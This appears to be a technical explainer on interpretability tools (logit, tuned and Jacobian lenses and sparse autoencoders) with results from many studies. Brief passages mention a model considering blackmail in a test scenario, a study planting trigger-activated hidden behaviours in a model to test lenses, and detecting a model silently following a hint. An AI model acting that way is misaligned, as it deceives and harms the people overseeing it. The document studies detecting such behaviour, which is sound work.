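Some papers call one of the two methods by the other's name. Bronzini and colleagues call the logit lens "Direct Logit Attribution", while *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* uses "logit lens" for readings of individual components. It is safest to check whether a paper projected single components or the whole stream.

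### Effects that pass through later layers

Both methods skip everything between the vector and the output. Suppose the head instead writes a "Mexico" direction at right angles to both unembedding rows, and a later MLP block responds by writing (1, 0). The attribution is +1 for the MLP block and 0 for the head, although "peso" would get no boost without the head. Neither method can detect this indirect effect at the point where the head writes.

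Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, looked for such connections in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small by comparing what one component in the middle of the network writes with what a later component responds to. When Oskin scored the first through the unembedding matrix and the second in terms of its own layer, the correlation was −0.02, so this method missed the connection completely. When Oskin scored both using a table of the average input that each token produces at the later layer, the correlation rose to 0.28, which is still modest, and the connections beat a random control in 76% of cases.

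### Writing and erasing

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream by adding the negative of what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. To track how much of a component's output $c$ was still present in an activation $h$, they calculated

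$$\frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2},$$

which is about 1 while the output is fully there and 0 when it is gone.

For one head in the first layer, this ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of the third. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output. Janiak and colleagues repeated the run with that head's output subtracted from the information these six heads copy. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to the first-layer head rather than opposing it by coincidence.

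Erasure makes attributions hard to interpret. If one head adds 1.0 to the lead of "peso" and a later one subtracts 0.9, the first looks important even though only 0.1 of its contribution remains. The logit lens would show the lead shrinking from 1.0 to 0.1, as if the model had first predicted "peso" and then changed its prediction. In the four-layer model, the contributions of the first head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

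The most convincing part of the study is a set of four prompts, including "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model prefers "bottom" to "top", and attribution assigns a substantial share of that preference to the first-layer head. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its attribution hardly changed. The head favoured "bottom" whatever the text, so its output can't have depended on the cupboard sentence. When they did the same to other heads with high attributions, those attributions changed sharply. They recommend adding interventions and averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions like this one cancel.

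They studied only one head in one small model, but Oskin's results suggest that cancellation is common. Across eighteen models with up to 7 billion parameters, the contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net. At that ratio, a model reaches a net logit of 1 by adding about 8 and subtracting about 7. Some of this may not be strict erasure, in which a component removes what a specific earlier one wrote. Oskin attributes most of it to upkeep of the stream and reports that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of what it receives.

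How many components seem to matter then depends on how one counts. If one adds up contributions regardless of sign, a single prediction relies on 3,000 to 200,000 neurons and attention channels (the separate dimensions of a head's output). If one instead compares contributions with their net total, 53 components account for 90% of a prediction in Oskin's main model. The second count is bound to be much lower, because a small part of the positive contributions is enough to match the net total. A separate test gives better evidence that few components matter. When Oskin kept eight components at a position and set all the others there to zero, the model still produced the same token. With eight random components, it never did so in 115 predictions.

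### One token at a time

The unembedding matrix has one row per token, so a reading can only be a ranking of tokens. If the model's tokenizer splits "peso" into "pes" and "o", the best possible reading is "pes". Bronzini and colleagues count this as a match for "peso", which is reasonable in a test about currencies, but the same token could begin "pessimist". TransformerLens requires the answer to be a single token, and its example uses " road" with a space in front because that is a different token from "road".

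The prompt's format also affects whether the answer can be read this way. The unembedding matrix scores candidates for the next token, which may not be the answer even if the model has computed it. Bronzini and colleagues gave six models analogies in the form "king is to queen as son is to". Llama 4 Scout, by far the largest with 109 billion parameters, had the lowest accuracy (8%). It often predicted a space where the answer should have been, and the correct word was frequently among its top five tokens, so looking only at the top token would make it seem worse at analogies than GPT-2.

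With the same prompt about the son, OLMo-2's most likely next token was a question mark, at 6%, followed by "father" at 5%. The expected answer, "daughter", ranked 37th, and the logit lens returned none of the concepts on the researchers' list. The model may not have worked out the answer, or it may have treated the unfinished sentence as a question, and the lens can't distinguish these possibilities.

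### A correct count that doesn't reach the output

Components can also lower the logit of a particular token, which is known as suppression. Ferrando and colleagues describe heads in GPT-2 Small that improve the model's calibration by lowering the logit of a word from the context when earlier layers already predict it confidently.

Suppression may also produce errors. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models to count letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 10,000 prompts had the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing would score about 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the tuned ones about 40%. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while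 the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

The evidence that the models encode the correct count comes from linear probes, not from the lens. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers on words held out of their training. The probes also decoded the correct count when the model's answer was wrong.

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the model loses the count. At each step, they subtracted the probability of the correct digit from that of the digit the model eventually output, and averaged this gap over about 100 wrong answers. The table shows how much each late component widened the gap, in percentage points.

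| Component | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention block, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The larger and the instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern. Datta and colleagues conclude that late components override a correct answer.

The lens results alone don't establish this. The gap has to be positive at the output because the sample contains only wrong answers. If neither digit has much probability in earlier layers, the gap starts near zero and must widen somewhere, even if no component lowers the correct digit's probability. A component can also widen the gap by raising the wrong digit's probability. Some of the information also seems to be lost earlier. In Qwen2.5 3B, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

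An intervention gives some independent support. Datta and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 3B on prompts with a different word or letter and copied in activations from the original prompt, which should push the model back towards the original answer. Copying in the activations of one head in the last layer instead made the original answer less likely, by about 10–15% on their scale. A more direct test would be to disable the late components and see whether the models then count correctly.

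## Why are the middle layers hard to read, and does a correction help?

The logit lens works only where a layer writes in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode, and only the last few layers have to do so. Earlier layers can store "Mexico" along any direction, provided that later layers can move it to the direction that the matrix maps to "Mexico".

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found several signs of this mismatch. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they calculated which dimensions of the activations vary and which vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar these patterns were. The logit lens also leaves out whatever the later layers add on average. If the later layers raise the score of " the" in nearly every text, the logit lens will rank " the" too low at earlier layers.

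In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction over many texts was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own average at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token at more than half of the layers was often the current input token. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2.

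### The tuned lens

To correct for these differences, Belrose and colleagues trained a separate map for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the constant vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what later layers add on average. Training starts from the plain logit lens and adjusts this affine map to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The resulting lens matched the final predictions better than the logit lens did in all the model families tested.

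The risk with this training target is that the map can learn to use any cue at layer $\ell$ that helps predict the final answer, even if the model works out that answer only later. Belrose and colleagues point out that training a lens on the model's own predictions does not reward it for learning more than the model has learned. However, the lens can still produce an answer that the model has not yet worked out at layer $\ell$.

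A toy model with three numbers in its residual stream shows how. The unembedding matrix uses the three numbers as scores for "Mexico", "peso" and "the", in that order. At a middle layer, texts about Mexico have the activation (0, 0, 1) and all other texts have (0, 0, 0). The later layers move the third number to the first position. If that number is above ½, they also write a 2 in the second position. A text about Mexico therefore ends with (1, 2, 0), and the model outputs "peso".

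At the middle layer, the logit lens returns "the", which is noise. A tuned lens can match the final layer perfectly by mapping (0, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 0), so it returns "peso" at a layer where the model has so far computed only "Mexico".

Results from 2026 on the benefits of the tuned lens are mixed. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained models with units designed to be readable and found that a tuned lens revealed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the raw projection did. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can be used to explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 held-out prompts and found no significant effect on its results, though it trained the tuned lens only once.

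Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the lenses in more detail in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The tuned lens was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 4.5's next token at every depth. In the first third of the network, however, its token directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, and the two lenses gave nearly identical readings when the researchers removed the constant $b_\ell$. This constant is the same for every text, so the tuned lens's better predictions in these layers did not come from reading more from the activation.

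### The Jacobian lens

The same paper introduces a correction that doesn't use the model's final answers as a training target. It measures how small changes at one layer affect the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$th number of the final activation per unit of change in the $j$th number at layer $\ell$. The Jacobian lens averages these tables over many contexts:

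$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one, since attention can carry the effect forward. The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

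where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens.

In practice, the calculation differs slightly from the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the released code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. It also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose activations are atypical.

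In the toy model, a tiny change to the third number never moves it across the threshold of ½, so the change affects only the first number. The Jacobian lens therefore maps (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0) and returns "Mexico".

| | "Mexico" | "peso" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's final scores | 1 | 2 | 0 |

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains the difference between the lenses in much the same way. A very small change doesn't set off the further processing that a strongly active concept would. This explanation holds only if the later layers respond abruptly. If those layers instead wrote "peso" in proportion to the third number, the Jacobian lens would return "peso" too.

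Averaging can also hide a concept. If a direction raises the logit of "peso" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady over later tokens and similar across contexts. Measurements on four open models agreed. They also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any single text. The lens may therefore miss a concept that matters a great deal if the model uses it differently in each context.

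### Questions with a known intermediate step

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that neither appears in the prompt nor is the next token. For instance, to give the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, it has to identify "Mars". The other sets involve foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, planned rhymes, misspelled words and passages that evoke an unnamed concept. The researchers counted how often the intermediate concept was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score.

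The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the multi-step factual questions and the evocative passages, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing on the rhymes and the evocative passages, where the next token was a line break or a full stop.

On the planet question, for example, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards (with the network's depth scaled from 0 to 100). The logit lens returned only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red".

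This is good evidence that the lens can find a concept when researchers know what to look for. It doesn't show how far to trust an unexpected word, because irrelevant tokens near the top of the list don't lower the score.

Better coordinates may also explain less of the gain than the method's rationale suggests. According to the review, versions of the lens that measure effects only at the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens on these tests, so most of the lead came from including later positions. That makes sense for a concept like "Mars", which the model may be ready to output soon but not as the next word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the effects are concentrated on nearby positions and on a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others.

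### Swapping the intermediate step

The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction at each layer, namely its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to replace one concept with another. For a source concept with direction $v_s$ and a target with direction $v_t$, they put the two side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculated

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

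The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the activation's coordinates along the two directions, even if the directions are not at right angles, and $\sigma$ swaps these coordinates. The rest of the activation stays the same.

With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8". After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" along Jacobian-lens directions inside the model, it answered "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a randomly chosen one from the same category. The top answer changed to the one that fits the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often. In a separate test on the multi-step questions, deleting the intermediate concept's Jacobian-lens direction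 changed the output about twice as much as deleting its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses "spider" to find "8".

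Swaps were less reliable when one concept served several purposes. If the model uses a single representation of France, replacing it with China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such functions for countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The paper's wider thesis is that these concepts form a "global workspace", a term from theories of consciousness, but the lens can be useful even if that is wrong.

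### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 had the opposite result. It used 60 held-out prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, where the ranks at the remaining layer differed by one place. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens's median rank for the model's top token was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

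The first fit used only 30 sequences, but this probably isn't the main reason the middle layers are hard to read. A second fit with 150 sequences gave nearly the same results. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat both other lenses on their intermediate-step tests. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared fits on the model Qwen3-VL-8B, and the lens's directions seemed to change from layer to layer in much the same way with 100 prompts as with 1,000.

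Skipping the first positions of each sequence mattered more. When the replication skipped the first 32, the typical rank in early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, but the lens still did worse in every comparison.

The choice of test is a better explanation. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on next-token prediction, and the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper on this measure. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction has less to fix.

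A second test in the replication is harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens is supposed to reflect what the model may output later, yet at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small it gave each of the next five tokens a probability several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew for tokens further ahead. Still, the lens could reflect a general readiness to mention a concept without predicting which word will come three tokens later. The replication shows that the lens predicts GPT-2's text poorly. It didn't test whether the lens finds intermediate steps in GPT-2, which may be too weak to answer many two-step questions.

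### Common tokens can inflate a score

More generally, a lens can score well on next-token rank without using the activation. Commas, spaces and words such as "the" make up a large share of any text, so a lens that always listed the most common tokens first would often rank the correct next token highly.

In GPT-2, the final normalization and unembedding add an amount to each token's logit that depends on the token but not on the text. In the replication, this amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Much of the lenses' apparent accuracy at that layer therefore came from this fixed amount. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer after the subtraction, so token frequency doesn't explain the difference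 between them.

Another experiment in the replication shows how misleading the effect can be. Keeping only the largest 1% of entries in the Jacobian matrix made the lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this version had just nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Its ranks had improved because its output hardly depended on the text.

Shuffling the activations between prompts would reveal a lens like this, because its score would barely change. Counting how many different tokens a lens returns also helps. Tests with known intermediate steps are less vulnerable, because a step such as "Mars" is rarely the next word in a text.

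### Larger open models

Results on larger models are better, but uneven. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. The replication succeeded on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words, both for reading the concept and for intervening on it. It failed on the rhyme and arithmetic tests. The reviewer thought experimental error or a weaker model might be the cause. Scores on the evocative passages were poor, but the reviewer still counted this test as a success because it accepted only one answer and related words ranked well above others.

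On the multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more. We would expect this if the direction for "France" simply overlapped with the one for "Paris". The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and contained many such pairs, and may be right. But the swaps on multi-step questions are the original paper's most important evidence, and this replication doesn't independently confirm them. The reviewer also tried a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with only four prompts. The lens seemed to do reasonably well, though the reviewer did little checking.

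The article *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26 of 34, while the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. This is a single prompt, but readers can try others using the fitted lenses for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models in Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*.

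Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on hidden behaviours rather than reasoning steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B so that a trigger in the prompt would set off a behaviour, such as steering its answers to a particular topic. They then decoded the differences between the new and the original weights. Because they had planted the behaviour, they knew which words a good lens should rank highly. The Jacobian lens gave these words a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely gave them a better rank once the layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

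A refined version, the J++-lens, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and gives little or negative weight to clusters whose readings make no sense. The weights come from prompts with known intermediate steps, so a high score on similar prompts would be partly circular. The test with planted behaviours avoids this problem.

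Few of these studies compare the lens with a method that uses only the text. A reader's comment on the review describes one such comparison, which tested whether each method could detect when a Qwen2.5-7B model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs without the hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591.

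### Is the early noise in the model or in the lens?

Even with the correction, readings from roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers hold few concepts that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read the concepts that are there. Calculating the Jacobian for an early layer means working backwards through nearly the whole network, so errors can build up over many layers.

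*R-lens* presents a version that limits this build-up by treating some quantities as constants, including the scale the model uses to normalize the residual stream. On open models with up to 284 billion parameters, this version found known intermediates more often than the Jacobian lens, except on the smallest model of each of the two architectures tested. In the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it returned "basketball" at the word "Jordan" from layer 4, while the Jacobian lens did so from layer 20.

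An earlier reading could still be an association that the model doesn't use, so the post also tested removing the intermediate's direction on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. At least some of the early noise therefore seems to come from the lens.

### Concepts longer than one token

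All of these corrections still use the model's vocabulary as the list of concepts. When Claude considered blackmail in a test scenario, the top entries in the Jacobian lens were the fragments "black" and "ext".

Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it without using it. They then averaged the activations at the ends of the passages and turned the average into a direction that separates the word from the others. On 126 multi-step questions, this lens recovered long intermediate answers such as "photosynthesis" about as well as short ones, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on answers with more tokens.

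But the template lens sometimes skipped to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Both methods fit a linear predictor of what the model will say, which supports the idea that this kind of training causes the skipping. The template lens also needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

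## How do sparse autoencoders find concepts without a list of them?

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions by rebuilding each activation from a few of them. Unlike the lenses, it starts with no list of tokens or words, so people work out afterwards what the directions mean.

Sparse autoencoders use the sparsity assumption from the clock-face example, that the mixture with the fewest active features is the best guess. Barez and colleagues point out that older methods based on this assumption usually search for the best mixture separately for each vector, which is too slow for modern language models. A sparse autoencoder is instead a small network trained to predict the mixture in one step.

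### From an activation to latents and back

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of values $z$, one for each latent. The dictionary then turns these values into an approximation of the activation, $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, so $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. The autoencoder has far more latents than the activation has numbers. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, an autoencoder for activations of 4,096 numbers has about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

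Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the dictionary has three latents. The encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary, and all the offsets are zero. A text about Mexico has the activation (1, 1).

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with (1, 1) | Value after ReLU | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the Americas" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| "Mexico" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
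| "music" | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | 0 | nothing |

Two latents are active, and their directions add up to (1, 1), so the reconstruction is perfect. The latents have names here only for convenience, and a real autoencoder would number them instead.

The standard training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. On its own, it would allow any mixture that adds up to the activation, however many latents the mixture used. The second term, known as the L1 penalty, rewards a small total of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty uses this total because the number of active latents, though more natural to penalize, stays the same when a value changes slightly and so gives ordinary training no signal. Most autoencoders also fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise,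 training could halve all the values and double the lengths, which would halve the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty also makes training favour values that are slightly too low, an effect called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the perfect reconstruction above has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the penalty. If both values fall to 0.9, the error rises to 0.02 but the penalty falls to 0.36, so the total loss falls to 0.38.

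Researchers check reconstructions by measuring explained variance, and by putting $\hat h$ into the model in place of $h$ and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. The two measures can disagree. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-1.7B with a target of 80 or 160 active latents. The target made little difference to explained variance, but the model's predictions generally worsened less with 160. The small part of an activation that an autoencoder misses can therefore include information the model uses.

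### Other ways to enforce sparsity

TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty. Instead, they keep the $K$ largest latent values and set the rest to zero, so no penalty shrinks the values they keep. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

BatchTopK lets some activations use more latents than others by keeping the $B \times K$ largest latent values across a batch of $B$ activations. When someone later reads a single activation, there is no batch to compare it with, so the autoencoder instead keeps values above a fixed threshold calibrated on the training data. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that BatchTopK improved reconstruction at the same average sparsity, but did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

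JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and 0.9 stays at 0.9. With a plain ReLU, the encoder could exclude the 0.3 only by lowering its offset, which would also reduce the 0.9. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes this as separating whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active. JumpReLU autoencoders penalize the number of active latents directly, and they use an approximate gradient because that count doesn't provide a useful one.

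Some latents also end up "dead", meaning they are never active. *Qwen-Scope* counters this with an extra loss term and reports a negligible number of dead latents in nearly all its autoencoders. Other latents have the opposite problem and are active almost everywhere. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for this that eliminated all latents active more than 10% of the time.

### How a latent gets its name

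Researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. These texts reveal little about the latent's weaker activations, and nothing about texts where it should have been active but wasn't. If the twenty strongest examples all mention Mexico, the latent could stand for Mexico, Latin America or Spanish-speaking countries. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) note that most work relies on such examples. Some studies also measure precision, the share of a latent's activations that fit its name, but few measure recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the latent.

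Researchers can also name a latent by multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix and listing the tokens it promotes, which is direct logit attribution applied to the dictionary. This name describes the latent's effect on the output, which may differ from what activates it. A latent that is active on "Mexico" might promote "peso", and both names would be correct. The list can also be meaningless, especially in early layers, for the same reasons that the logit lens often fails there.

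Each layer has tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. In the procedure McDougall and colleagues used, a language model is given some texts that activate a latent and some that don't, and writes an explanation that serves as the label. A model then uses the explanation to predict which texts in a shuffled list activate the latent, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

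A high score can come from an easy test. If a latent is active only on the word "plaintiff" and the inactive texts are chosen at random, the label "legal documents" will score well, because few random texts are legal documents. A high score is also weak evidence that training found anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) obtained a score of 0.87 from autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values, compared with 0.90 from fully trained ones.

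An accurately named latent may still be of little use. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of research notes from Anthropic, write that many latents are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular tokens. They therefore trained an autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations averaged over each turn of a conversation. In one conversation with a wrong answer to a number puzzle, an ordinary autoencoder's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged autoencoder had a latent for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten (74% against 95%), since ordinary latents often contain exact words from the text.

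Someone interested in a particular concept can collect texts with and without it and look for the latents whose average values differ most between the two sets. This is quicker than reading thousands of the latents' labels, but it requires labelled examples, as a supervised probe does.

### A spelling test

The first letter of a word is a useful test case because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model Gemma-2-2B with text such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few solved examples. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word being spelled. They then searched Gemma Scope, a collection of open autoencoders from Google DeepMind, for the latent most similar to each probe.

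For each probe, one latent or at most a few stood out as similar to it, but none of the autoencoders matched the probes' accuracy. Autoencoders with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision but low recall, while those with many tended to have letter latents with low precision but high recall.

A single latent can miss some instances of a concept if the autoencoder splits that concept across several latents. In one autoencoder for the first layer, latent 7112 was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on words starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best latent for a concept and then added the next best. They counted a split if this raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

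A split like this does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and add together. Splitting a concept into many pieces is worse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that a larger dictionary replaces with separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The larger dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, although the model may use that concept. The paper also cites a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only about a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented new concepts.

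### The missing word "short"

Absorption is harder to notice. In an autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

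Latent 1085 also carried the information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed latent 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they removed any other latent. When they first took the "S" direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

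The loss function explains why this happens. In the two-number example, suppose that texts about other American countries have the activation (1, 0). The latents for "the Americas" and "Mexico" together rebuild (1, 1), the activation of a text about Mexico, with values that add up to 2. But training could instead turn the "Mexico" latent to point along (0.71, 0.71), so that it rebuilds (1, 1) by itself with a value of 1.41. The encoder can then keep "the Americas" inactive on texts about Mexico while leaving it active for other American countries. Every reconstruction is still perfect, and the L1 penalty is lower. Penalizing the number of active latents instead would also favor this change, because texts about Mexico would need only one latent rather than two.

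Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, as "Mexico" can occur only with "the Americas", the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

To measure absorption in the language models, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and had a direction that overlapped with the probe's. Absorption occurred in all the autoencoders they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and was more common in those with more latents or fewer active at a time. The real rate is probably higher, since this measure misses cases where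 several latents together produce the effect or the letter's main latent is still weakly active. The measure also can't be used beyond layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the last position.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. A latent for deception could look right on every example someone inspects and still be inactive on one kind of deception, and reading the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

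A similar distortion, called composition, affects concepts that are independent but often occur together. The autoencoder can use fewer latents by learning one for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle".

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, to reduce these problems. The latents have a fixed order, and training asks for a good reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, for several values of $m$:

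$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M}\lVert h - \hat h_{1:m}\rVert^2 + \text{extra term against dead latents}.$$

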